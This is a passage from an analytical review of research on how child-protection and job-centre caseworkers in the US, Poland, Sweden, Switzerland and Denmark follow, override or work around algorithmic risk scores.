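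When a score contradicted their view, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Sometimes they said it gave too much weight to history. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Workers also suspected that particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, had raised a score too much. In other cases they said the tool lacked context, such as the fact that a child did not stay overnight with the parent named in earlier allegations.

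Many of these explanations were reasonable, since the model did leave out the current report, but others were guesses. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, for example, but the Douglas tool did not use them. The training lasted three hours and did not cover the technical details, and some staff admitted they had not read the materials. The transcripts record how workers defended their decisions, but judging whether a team was right to screen out a child with a score of 19 would require data on later outcomes.

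Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but their sample was too small to rule out odds of screening in that were three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

The meetings were part of a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score in that trial were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in 207 referrals. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter, and that the trial could not detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because COVID-19 disrupted it. The Douglas trial also assigned access by team and day. A family's first report might go to a team without the score and its next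 report to a team with it, which makes any long-term comparison between the two groups harder to interpret.

### A score that appeared only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a third county, a large and unnamed one in the West, that introduced a score in December 2021. The county's case-management system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created something like an experiment. The data contain 129,479 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each a child named in a referral. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool modestly reduced screening-in for low-risk referrals, and that the effect faded after the first months.

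The evidence for this is weaker than the large dataset suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would measure how much the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed after the score was introduced. That requires knowing which meetings before the launch took place in the morning. In the limitations section, the authors write that they couldn't tell because the timestamps were unreliable, which made such a design "impossible to implement".

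Without that baseline, the tool's effect is hard to separate from other differences between morning and afternoon. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of the children they considered and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 for both groups. If the tool led teams to screen in fewer children, something else must have raised the morning rate.

The main regressions use only 6,845 observations and compare cases in which the team used the score with cases in which it did not. In the version with the most controls, using the score was associated with a screening-in rate about 9 percentage points lower for low- and medium-risk referrals, and 2 to 4 points lower for the others. But the supervisors who led the meetings chose whether to consult the score, so the referrals for which they consulted it may have differed from the rest.

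A separate analysis of 22,792 observations compares cases with and without an available score. It shows a fall of about 4 points for low-risk referrals and a rise of about 5 for high-risk ones. The high-risk result seems inconsistent with the abstract's statement that the effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals. One table also links use of the score to fewer new reports within two years, but another links it to more. Vaithianathan helped build the Allegheny and Larimer tools, though the paper's findings are modest and not especially favorable to them.

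Recorded use of the score rose while its apparent effect shrank. This fading is the most interesting result, if it is real. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the score or learned to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. These explanations have very different implications, but all would leave the same entries in the agency's records, so an agency can't tell whether a score affects what staff do by counting how often they open it.

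The tool's colour display may also have affected decisions. It coloured risk categories from green to red, so two referrals with almost identical predictions could appear in different colours. Teams were more likely to screen a referral in, and to assign it to a formal investigation, when its prediction was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red. The authors found no such increase at the other colour boundaries, and at one of them screening-in unexpectedly fell, so the red effect needs confirmation.

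### How a score can help workers who do not follow it

In Larimer County, children seem to have done better when teams had the score, but it is unclear why. At each score, teams screened in nearly the same share of children for investigation with the tool as without it. More recently, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reported a more straightforward result from Northampton County, Pennsylvania. In a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals, supervisors with the score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

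| County and source | Which cases had a score | Did staff act on high scores? | Effect on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larimer: Grimon and Mills | Random households | No overall change | Fewer injury admissions (p = 0.068) |
| Douglas, transcripts: Eiermann and colleagues | Random teams | In two decisions | No data |
| Douglas, full trial: Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Random teams, by day | Slightly | Too little data to tell |
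| Unnamed western county: Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning meetings | Unclear | Conflicting figures |
| Northampton: Baron and colleagues | Randomised | Yes, for the highest-risk children | Fewer later reports |

The Larimer result is possible because a team can investigate the same number of high-scoring children but choose different ones. Suppose 100 children have high scores, 10 of them are in serious danger, and the agency investigates 30 of the 100 with or without the tool. If using the tool raises the number of children in danger among those 30 from 4 to 7, three more of them get a visit while the investigation rate stays at 30%.

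There are good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. Many already had an open case, and 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might add little. The score predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care, but not whether a visit now would help, which is what the team needs to know.

Grimon and Mills found several signs that teams chose better when they had the score. The children these teams screened out went on to have a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than children screened out by teams without the score. Among screened-in families, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. The investigators did not normally see the scores themselves. Among high-scoring children, teams without the score tended to investigate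 those with fewer recent hospital visits of the kinds counted in the harm index, but teams with the score showed no such tendency.

The researchers think the score changed what teams paid attention to. It summarised the family's history, which may have freed time to consider what was new in the call. When teams had the score, their discussion notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty.

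This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A model trained to tell from the notes whether a team had seen a score did only slightly better than guessing. The size of the health effect is also a little surprising. Teams investigated about 30% of the children at the first referral. If better choices about those visits produced the whole average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations, the gain per visited child must have been about 0.17 standard deviations larger than under the unaided teams' choices. That is over a third of the gap between children in foster care and other children, although visits after later reports may account for part of the improvement.

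The score itself may not have been necessary for the trial's main effect. Looking up any score could have reminded the team to think about the family's history, and a checklist might do the same. In 11% of the cases that should have had a score, the team tried to look it up but the tool failed to show one. Those children did no better than children in the comparison group, but there were too few of them to rule out a benefit as large as the main effect.

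Timing may explain much of the contrast with Douglas County. Larimer teams saw the score after hearing the report but before discussing it, so the score could influence what they discussed. Douglas teams saw it after they had formed a view, so it mainly served to confirm or challenge that view. However, nobody has randomly varied the timing within one county, and the two studies measured different things. The Douglas researchers looked for moments when a team changed its mind. If the score changed the course of a Larimer team's discussion, the team would have had no earlier decision to reverse, and an observer might have concluded that the score had no effect.

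Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a tool may have no effect if staff are free to disregard it, so an agency that wants an effect may have to enforce the tool with a rule. They suggest a presumption that teams screen in high-risk referrals unless they give reasons for an override, much like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. The Larimer trial offers some evidence that a tool can help without such a rule, since the teams there appear to have benefited without one. The trial also shows why agreement with the score would be a poor target for managers. Teams that investigated children strictly in order of score would have agreed with the tool perfectly, but they might have sent more investigators to Hispanic and low-income families without protecting more children.

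### Teams as a condition of review

In all three western counties, a group made the decision. Larimer teams had to agree unanimously. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to consider as many as four referrals. A group has some advantages as a check on a score. Members bring different knowledge, they have to give reasons aloud, and one person with doubts can stop the others from moving on. One person's doubts did this in both of the Douglas decisions that changed.

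Haim and Vaithianathan argue that group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern, even if the agency tells staff to presume that high scores are right. They could not test this with their data, because the county had no such presumption and every referral in the main process went to a team. Grimon and Mills also had no individual decision-makers to compare with their teams, but they did compare teams of different sizes. The tool's overall benefit did not clearly vary with team size, though larger teams seemed to reduce some health gaps between groups of children more. Managers had not assigned team sizes at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

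The Douglas transcripts show that group discussion can also lead a team to dismiss a warning. When a score of 19 contradicted the team's decision, members gave one another reasons to discount it. This guarded very well against automation bias, but it would have made them just as likely to dismiss a correct warning. Larimer teams may have been better able to judge the score, because they knew what it covered and heard the new allegation before they saw it. At the end of the trial, supervisors there could still explain correctly that the tool summarised history and did not measure every kind of future risk.

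This kind of review is labour-intensive. Larimer teams averaged about 20 minutes per decision, so a team of five spent around 100 minutes of staff time on each referral. State law there requires child-protection agencies to decide in groups. An agency that adopts a score to save labour is more likely to give it to one person with a queue of cases, and the western trials provide little evidence of how well that person would check the score.

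## Profiling of the unemployed in Poland, Sweden and Switzerland

In the job centres of Poland, Sweden and the Swiss canton of Fribourg, one official usually met the jobseeker and decided alone, using a statistical profile as an aid. A profile estimates how hard it will be for an unemployed person to find work, and offices use it to ration coaching, training and other help. Staff in all three places could depart from the profile, but how easily they could do so varied a great deal.

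### Poland: a questionnaire that fixed the help on offer

Poland profiled its unemployed from 2014 to 2019. Jędrzej Niklas describes the system in an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG. The employment office recorded eight facts at registration, such as age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. A clerk then collected 15 more in a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list, such as 22 possible answers for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software computed a score and assigned the person to one of three profiles. Profile I held 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

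The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), the system classed a third of jobseekers as lacking "employment potential", which formally excluded them from most programmes.

Before profiling, clerks had wide discretion over who got help because there was so little help to give. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on a programme in 2011. About 90% of those registered belonged to groups with legal priority, so the law hardly narrowed the choice. The labour ministry could not give orders to the local offices, which had answered to local government since 2000, but it could propose laws and supply software, and it did both for profiling.

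In Poland, the profile was officially advice, and clerks could change it. The usually cited figure is that they changed under 1% of profiles. The exact rate is uncertain, but research on the offices supports the view that changes were rare. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. It attributes this reluctance partly to the policy, which was ambiguous and came with electronic surveillance, and also to working conditions, managers' interpretations of the policy, and individual clerks' attitudes to responsibility for the decision.

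This differs from automation bias, because many Polish clerks distrusted the tool but still left its result in place. *How context matters* (2025), a later article on the same scheme, argues that research on human oversight has focused on mental limitations like this bias and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers work. If that is right, training clerks to be more sceptical would have done little to raise the Polish override rate.

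### Overrides that leave no trace

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this easily during the interview. A jobseeker might explain in several sentences why she was out of work, and the clerk had to record this as one of the 22 answers. A clerk who chose the answer with the resulting profile in mind had in effect decided the profile before the software calculated it.

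The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in its article *Poland* that in many places the computer-generated profile in effect determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes staff adjusted the decision to fit what the jobseeker expected.

Suppose a clerk handles 100 jobseekers, formally changes one profile and steers the answers in nine other interviews. The official override rate is 1%, although the clerk's own judgment decided ten cases. Nobody knows how often clerks' judgment decides the profile in Poland. In the records, the nine steered cases look like agreement between clerk and computer, which also misleads anyone who later evaluates the tool. Because the steering left no trace, a supervisor could not tell whether it rescued people from a bad profile or favoured applicants the clerk liked.

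The scheme ended after outside criticism and a court ruling, not because of anything clerks had found wrong with individual profiles. Civil-society groups and the data protection authority had criticised it before it started, and the Panoptykon Foundation (2016) called its criteria discriminatory and opaque. The Constitutional Tribunal then ruled, on procedural grounds, that profiling violated data protection standards, and a later government withdrew the scheme.

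### Sweden: free to depart, in some directions

Sweden's public employment service introduced its profiling tool in 2020. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. The tool used 26 items of information to predict whether a person would find work without help within six months. It relied heavily on data about the person's postcode because the agency had little usable data on individuals. The agency reported that the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

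Caseworkers saw a recommendation but never the score. The recommendation was for independent search, job search assistance from a private company, or intensive support such as training or language courses. Caseworkers then met the jobseeker remotely, asked a set of standard questions and decided.

Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to depart from the recommendation by moving someone into job search assistance. The agency strongly advised against moving someone out of it, and caseworkers who did so had to record a reason. They could otherwise decide freely. Rambjer's count of recommendations and decisions comes from a slightly larger sample than the main analysis.

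| Algorithm recommended | Cases | Independent search | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 118,818 | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 7,068 | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 5,477 | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Staff overrode 13.5% of recommendations overall, counting only switches between independent search and a programme of either kind. They overrode about 9% of the recommendations for independent search and 54% of those for a programme. They still moved more people into programmes (10,953) than out of them (6,832), because the tool recommended independent search much more often.

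The override rate for programme recommendations may be too high. The agency's data had no field for the final decision, so Rambjer had to infer it, mostly from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker agreed to a course that began in the fourth month, the case could therefore count as an override.

Caseworkers made many of the overrides to apply eligibility rules that the algorithm did not contain, not because they doubted its prediction. They recorded 3,161 reasons for departing from job search assistance. In about 1,900 of these cases, the jobseeker already had some work or a job about to start, sat on a company's board, or was getting help from another organisation. The agency's guidelines normally made such people ineligible.

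Swedish caseworkers could also correct the information about a jobseeker and run the tool again. Where a jobseeker had already been profiled at registration, the caseworker's first run of the tool at a meeting changed the recommendation in 5% of cases. Some of these changes must have come from honest corrections to what people had typed into an online form, but a caseworker who altered an entry to get the recommendation she wanted would have left the same record.

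Caseworkers' decisions did not change abruptly at the score where the recommendation switched from a programme to independent job search. Rambjer concludes that the recommendation did not affect their decisions in borderline cases.

### Those most at risk and those who gain most

The Swedish tool ranked people by their risk of staying unemployed, but the agency also wanted to raise employment overall. These aims can conflict, for example when two candidates compete for one place on a course.

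| | Chance of a job without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Björn | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

Anna is at higher risk, so a tool that predicts risk perfectly will recommend her. The expected number of jobs is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 if she gets the place and 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90 if Björn gets it. A caseworker who overrides the tool in Björn's favour is giving more weight to the size of the gain, which statisticians call the treatment effect, than to need, and has not made a prediction error.

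Rambjer proves that ranking by risk serves both aims only if the gain from a programme falls steadily as a person's chance of finding work unaided rises. For example, if the course would lift Anna's chance to 45%, she should get the place on either ground. Rambjer contrasts this with pretrial detention, where detaining the defendant most likely to offend also prevents the most offending. In job centres, the gain is unlikely to follow this pattern for everybody, so caseworkers have a legitimate reason to override even an accurate score. The same reasoning applies to the child-welfare scores.

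### Did the Swedish overrides help?

Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so each caseworker saw a roughly random mix of people. Rambjer used this roughly random assignment to test the overrides against both aims.

To assess how well caseworkers judged need, Rambjer measured the share of people left to search alone who had full-time work within six months. A caseworker who is good at spotting people who can manage unaided should have a high share. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how people sent to a programme would have done without it. Rambjer therefore took everyone above a given score and compared caseworkers who left different shares of that group to search alone. She then extended the trend to a hypothetical caseworker who left all of them alone, to estimate the result under the algorithm.

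The caseworkers' figure was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's at the same overall share of people searching alone, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm was only 1.8 points better than random assignment.

For total employment, she compared jobseekers whose caseworkers often overrode with those whose caseworkers rarely did. An average override rate, compared with none, was associated with 1.4 points lower full-time employment within six months. By 12 months the estimated difference was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance, though earnings over the year were still about 3% lower.

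Swedish caseworkers thus seem to have done slightly worse than the tool on both counts, so if they gave the neediest less help in order to raise overall employment, they did not succeed. Rambjer's preferred explanation is that they tried to pick people who would benefit and misjudged who those were. The 12-month limit may hide later benefits from long training courses. Participants may also stop looking for work during a programme, but most of the fall in employment came from whom caseworkers chose rather than from the larger number they sent.

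The comparison is also a little unfair to the caseworkers. Following the tool strictly would have meant offering coaching to company directors and to people already getting help elsewhere, against the agency's guidelines. People whom caseworkers released from job search assistance for those two reasons found work less often than average, which lowers the caseworkers' score on need. Rambjer acknowledges that eligibility rules may explain part of the result. Her separate estimates for moves into and out of programmes are too imprecise to show which kind of move worsened the result.

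Overrides changed who got help. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure, this gap was larger than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of the Swedish-born to programmes. More frequent overriding was associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born and made no clear difference for immigrants, so caseworkers did not narrow the gap by finding more Swedish-born people whom a programme would quickly help into work.

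### Fribourg: a prediction with nothing to override

The employment service in Fribourg tested a tool that predicted how many days a new jobseeker would need to find work. The tool made no recommendations, but the service hoped that caseworkers would give more support to those predicted to take a long time. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers.

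After the first meeting, caseworkers answered questions about the person's motivation, self-confidence and job applications, and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The software combined the answers with administrative records. It then showed its prediction for a randomly chosen half of each caseworker's clients, so the researchers could compare how each caseworker treated clients with and without a visible prediction.

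The algorithm's predictions were poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Both underestimated the duration, the caseworkers by 82 days on average and the algorithm by 65. That may be why about 60% of the algorithm's predictions still differed from the caseworker's estimate in the right direction.

Caseworkers changed their minds only a little, which was reasonable given how weak the tool was. About three months later, they gave new estimates for 1,174 of the jobseekers. Caseworkers who had seen a prediction lowered their estimates by about 8 days more than those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. For jobseekers with predictions of 90 days or less, the extra reduction was about 24 days. By then caseworkers had also learned a lot from the jobseekers, which may have outweighed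 the effect of the prediction.

Their behaviour changed more, but in the opposite direction to what the service intended. When a prediction was 90 days or less, showing it raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. People with long predictions got no more early meetings than before. Sanctions, places on programmes and the number of job applications required stayed much the same.

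Among jobseekers predicted to be unemployed only briefly, showing the prediction also raised the chance of finding work within three months by nearly 7 percentage points, with no sign of lower pay afterwards. Arni and Körtner report faster exits from unemployment at 12 months too, but that estimate is much less certain. The tool therefore probably helped some people, but they already seemed likely to find work soon.

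The increase in meetings was largest, about 13 points, when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment, and it was zero when the caseworker had expected 91 to 180 days. These groups are small and the estimates rough, but the pattern resembles selective adherence.

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Swiss offices are judged on an index that gives half its weight to getting people off benefits quickly, and supervisors discuss the results with staff. If a person with a prediction of 60 days is still unemployed after 200, the caseworker can no longer say that the case was hard. In their view, caseworkers met such people early to avoid having to explain a bad result. They reject the simpler explanation that caseworkers always favour easy cases, because without predictions, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected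 to find work quickly.

The reputational explanation fits the data but remains a conjecture, because the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. A short prediction might instead have made caseworkers more confident that a small push would be enough. Under either explanation, an audit of formal decisions would have missed the effect, because what changed was how caseworkers spent their time.

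### What an override cost

| | Poland | Sweden, 2022 | Fribourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff saw | One of three profiles | A recommended type of support | A predicted number of days |
| Cost of departing from it | Electronic surveillance and responsibility for the change | Committee approval, a recorded reason or nothing, depending on the direction | No approval or reason, but possible blame if the person stayed unemployed longer |
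| Override rate | Usually cited as under 1% of profiles | 13.5% of decisions | None, because the tool recommended nothing |

The difference between the Polish and Swedish override rates cannot be explained only by how much effort an override took, since the tools, offices and jobseekers also differed. Comparing the two kinds of override within Sweden is more informative. Caseworkers moved almost 11,000 people into intensive support against the recommendation, which they could do without a committee, but moved nobody into job search assistance, which required one. The committee was not the only obstacle, because job search assistance was generally open only after 180 or 250 days of unemployment, and most people in the data had been unemployed for only a few weeks.

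Sweden abolished the committee requirement in April 2023. The agency replaced the algorithm at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate how much the requirement had held caseworkers back.

In Poland, openly overriding the system was harder for clerks than steering answers, and this difficulty may have hidden their discretion without removing much of it. In Fribourg, caseworkers could disagree with a prediction without any effort, but they objected to the questionnaire, which they found slow and repetitive. Early in the project they largely refused to fill it in, and without it there was no prediction to depart from. Participation reached about 90% only after supervisors had made the questionnaire more or less compulsory and staff had received further training.

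Sweden's requirement to record a reason was less of a burden on caseworkers than a committee's veto, and unlike a veto, it let evaluators check the reasons against what happened later. Of the people caseworkers described as likely to find work unaided, 62% had a full-time job within six months, compared with an estimated 56% of jobseekers in general. The figure was only about 24% when the recorded reason was that the jobseeker had declined the help. Rambjer suggests that having to justify an override may have made caseworkers more careful, but the agency did not collect reasons for the other overrides, so there is nothing to compare these with.

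## Danish profiling in job centres and child protection

Denmark introduced a national profiling tool for newly unemployed people in 2015, and several Danish organisations have tried to build risk scores for child protection. Danish job-centre staff had less to override than their Swedish colleagues, because the tool only flagged people at high risk and did not recommend what help to give them. The best documented child-protection score also made no recommendations, and it never got beyond a small pilot. Nobody has published an override rate for either tool. The Danish studies are more informative about what caseworkers know that is missing from a model's data, and about errors in a score that a caseworker should catch.

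### A warning for the jobseeker and the caseworker

People who claim unemployment insurance in Denmark must register on a government website, where they can then answer 12 questions about their education, job search and expectations. About 40% answer them. Software from the Danish Employment Agency combines the answers with administrative records and predicts whether the person will be out of work for six months or more. A chapter of Rasmussen's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Essays on the Effectiveness of Active Labor Market Policies* (2021), describes and evaluates the tool. Rasmussen wrote the chapter with the economists Nikolaj Harmon and Robert Mahlstedt.

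Until September 2017 the tool was a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions. The agency built it from the records of people who claimed benefits between 2011 and 2013. The questions covered age, ethnic origin, education, recent work, industry and time spent on benefits. Anyone aged 29 or over who had not had paid work in the previous year counted as high risk, and anyone who had just left a construction job counted as low risk.

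For some people, origin determined the risk group. Two 40-year-olds might both have worked in shops, drawn no unemployment benefit in the past year and spent little of the past five years on public support. The tree would put the one of Danish origin in the low-risk group and the one who had immigrated from a non-Western country in the high-risk group. The caseworker saw which group a person was in, but could not tell from that alone that origin had decided it.

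High-risk jobseekers saw an extra paragraph at the end of the survey stating that "it could be challenging for you to get back into employment" and advising them to make a plan with their caseworker. The tool did not specify what the plan should contain, so a caseworker who offered a high-risk person only the usual meetings was not overriding it.

In *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler*, the Danish Institute for Human Rights warns that public-sector profiling models create a risk of discrimination. It wants the Ministry of Justice to issue guidance for authorities on assessing a model's effects both before adopting it and while using it. Municipalities have also adopted their own tools, such as Asta, which likewise predicts long-term unemployment. In 2022, Denmark's data protection authority took the view that municipalities need a clear basis in legislation for such intrusive profiling.

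### Did the warning help?

Rasmussen and her co-authors used the tree's age limits to estimate the effect of the warning. For some groups, the tree rated a person just under 28 as low risk and an otherwise similar person just over 28 as high risk. If the two differ in no other way, any later difference between them should come from the warning.

Among 1,636 people close to an age limit of 28 or 29, those just above it were about 14 percentage points less likely to be on unemployment benefits 26 weeks later. This effect is large, since 40% of the whole group were still on benefits then. Among 4,863 people close to limits of 54 or 56, the difference was about 5 points and could more easily be due to chance. Both differences had disappeared after a year.

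It is unclear whether the people who left unemployment benefits found work. The estimated rise in employment after six months was about 3 points for the younger group, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 18. Some people may have moved to other benefits or lived on their own means. A discouraging message could lead people to do this, which was not what the agency wanted.

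The comparison also failed a basic check, which is that people just above and just below the age limit should be similar. In the younger group, those just above the limit were 14 percentage points more likely to be men. In the older group, previous wages and education differed. The researchers tested many characteristics, so a few differences could have arisen by chance, and adjusting for them did not change the results. But people on either side of the limit may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. The researchers conclude that only further evaluation, preferably a randomised trial, could settle the matter.

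Jobseekers and their caseworkers received the same warning, so even a sound result would not have separated the caseworkers' response from the jobseekers'. The Fribourg experiment is better evidence on caseworkers because it randomised what they saw.

### What caseworkers wanted from AI

In October 2019, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with the Danish social workers' union, where they asked caseworkers which decisions they would hand to an algorithm (*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, 2021). Between 35 and 40 caseworkers took part, of whom 9 or 10 had worked in job centres. They discussed a fictional jobseeker, a 40-year-old woman with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on four decisions in her case.

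| Decision | AI may decide | AI may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move her to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Caseworkers mainly wanted advice that would help them persuade other people. Medical records cost money and a manager has to approve the expense, so a software recommendation could help a caseworker persuade the manager. One participant imagined telling a jobseeker that a proposal was based on what had helped most people in the same situation, not just on three cases the caseworker remembered. Using a tool this way could encourage selective adherence, because staff would have much more reason to cite its advice when it supported them than when it did not.

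Another caseworker said he would welcome a reminder that a jobseeker had failed to complete any of nine internships, but that "it should not be archived", because he was still the specialist who decided. His wish is understandable, because a stored recommendation can later be used as evidence against an official who departed from it. But without a record, nobody could find out how often staff followed the advice or whether they were right to.

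Some participants feared that relying on AI advice would weaken their own skills. One compared it to relying on satellite navigation and never learning to find your way around a city without it. Others worried that staff responsible for up to 50 people each would accept an easy answer, or that software advice would replace conversations with colleagues.

The votes are a poor guide to what would work in practice, as Flügge and colleagues argue. No one at the workshop opposed AI help with requesting medical records, which many considered a routine step. In later interviews, however, job-centre staff said the request can be delicate because a jobseeker may take it as a sign of distrust. One caseworker had recently held a first meeting in a psychiatric hospital, where asking for records was not obviously the right way to begin. The researchers also saw caseworkers struggle to understand the national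 prediction of long-term unemployment, whose value was unclear to them and to the jobseekers.

### Judgments that never reach the file

One job-centre caseworker told Flügge and colleagues about a woman who had used cannabis for years. Neither her cannabis use nor her treatment for it excused her from a jobseeker's duties, and the caseworker would have to sanction her if she missed a meeting. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment. A model trained on this file would treat her as having been ill, although the caseworker made the entry to protect her.

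Caseworkers also leave things out altogether. In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied a Danish job centre where staff had to classify people on welfare as either ready for work or ready only for activities that might lead to work. Many fitted neither description. They were too unwell for a normal job but could not document a permanent inability to work. Among themselves, caseworkers divided the second category into "light" cases, who might manage a part-time job with the right support, and "heavy" cases, for whom work was unrealistic because of their health, behaviour or other circumstances.

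Caseworkers could have written these labels down but chose not to, because they thought it would be wrong. The labels were provisional judgments of a person's character, which staff discussed and revised, and an entry in a file would have made them look like settled facts. One caseworker said of the distinction, "This is not something I can communicate."

In an invented example, 100 people are officially classed as not ready for work. Caseworkers privately regard 50 of them as light and 50 as heavy, and over the next year 20 of the light group and 2 of the heavy group find a part-time job. A model given only the official category would estimate a 22% chance for all 100 people, although the light group's chance was 40% and the heavy group's 4%. More data of the same kind would make the 22% more precise but would not separate the groups. The model could recover part of the difference if diagnoses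 or past internships happened to match the caseworkers' private labels, but it has no data to use where a label rests on how someone behaved in a meeting.

A caseworker who departs from such a model may therefore be right for reasons she will not put in writing. If her agency requires a reason for each override, as Sweden did for some decisions, she may give a more presentable one, and an evaluator will then test the wrong explanation. As with the steered answers in Poland, secrecy also protects bad judgments, such as a "heavy" label based on prejudice or one unpleasant meeting.

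### From Gladsaxe to Decision Support

Ratner and Schrøder studied all four attempts to develop a predictive model for Danish child protection and report that none was ever fully in use. The organisations behind them had cancelled, paused or greatly changed each one. A manager in one municipality had high hopes for prediction, telling Ratner and Elmholdt (*Algorithmic constructions of risk*, 2023) that it would allow staff to intervene with families more gently, before problems became severe.

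Gladsaxe, a municipality outside Copenhagen, had the best known of these plans. It wanted to combine public records about families with children and assign points for signs of trouble, such as a parent's unemployment or mental illness, a divorce, or missed appointments with the doctor or dentist. Staff could then have approached families about whom nobody had reported a concern. When the plan became widely known in 2018, critics attacked it as surveillance of ordinary families. The municipality never obtained the legal permission it needed to combine the data, and the project ended before caseworkers had any scores to follow or reject.

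Another project, Decision Support, was less ambitious because it scored only children who had already been reported. Danish municipalities must assess each report within 24 hours, and the number of reports rose by 42% between 2015 and 2019, to 138,088 a year. Researchers from Aarhus University and VIA University College built a score, inspired by the Allegheny tool, to help social workers with these assessments. They tried it with two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, between November 2018 and February 2019. Aarhus Universitet's *Kort projektbeskrivelse* (2022) stresses that the tool suggests no decision or action, and adds that the tool is not artificial intelligence because it cannot update itself.

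The model was trained on about 120,000 reports made in 2014 and 2015. It counted a child as maltreated if, within six months of a report, the authorities placed the child outside the home, began a preventive measure or received a severe new report. Preventive measures range from foster care to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club, so many of the children counted as maltreated may just have had families that received help. The final model used nine of roughly 300 possible inputs.

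Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, obtained the formula through a freedom-of-information request. Converted into ordinary units, the formula starts at about −0.035 for a newborn with no history and adds the following amounts.

| Fact about the child | Added to the raw score |
|---|---|
| Each year of age | 0.011 |
| Each earlier report in the past 90 days | 0.044 |
| This report: the child committed a crime | 0.060 |
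| This report: a parent misuses drugs or alcohol | 0.102 |
| This report: physical or sexual abuse | 0.148 |
| Each intervention in the past 180 days | 0.065 |

Reports made 90 to 180 days earlier and past placements outside the home also counted, but carried less weight. The software converted the raw score to a number from 1 to 10, on a scale from green to red, with each number covering a tenth of all reports. A 10 therefore meant only that a child was in the top tenth of reported children, but it is easy to mistake for near-certain danger.

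### How age took over the score

Hansen and colleagues did not have the training data, so they entered hypothetical children into the formula and changed one fact at a time. Age affected the score more than almost any other factor. Going from birth to 17 adds 0.19 to the raw score, more than a report of physical or sexual abuse adds. A 17-year-old with no concerns ever reported scores 8, while a newborn whose parents reportedly misuse drugs or alcohol scores 6.

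The tool scored only children with a report, so the untroubled 17-year-old would never have received a score. But one of the pilot cases suggests that the comparison is realistic. A two-year-old reported for suspected neglect received a score of 1. Under the formula, that is possible only if the tool ignored the report, because even one recent report would have raised a two-year-old's score to 2. If the tool counted only earlier reports, plus the three severe types in the table, a 17-year-old with a first report about skipping school would have scored 8, and the newborn would have scored 4.

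The age effect has a basis in Danish practice. Authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home, so age helps to predict what the authorities will do. It is much less clear that older children are in greater danger. Small children cannot easily tell anyone about abuse, and Hansen and colleagues found no research showing that being older in itself raises the risk. The training data also left out children who had never been reported.

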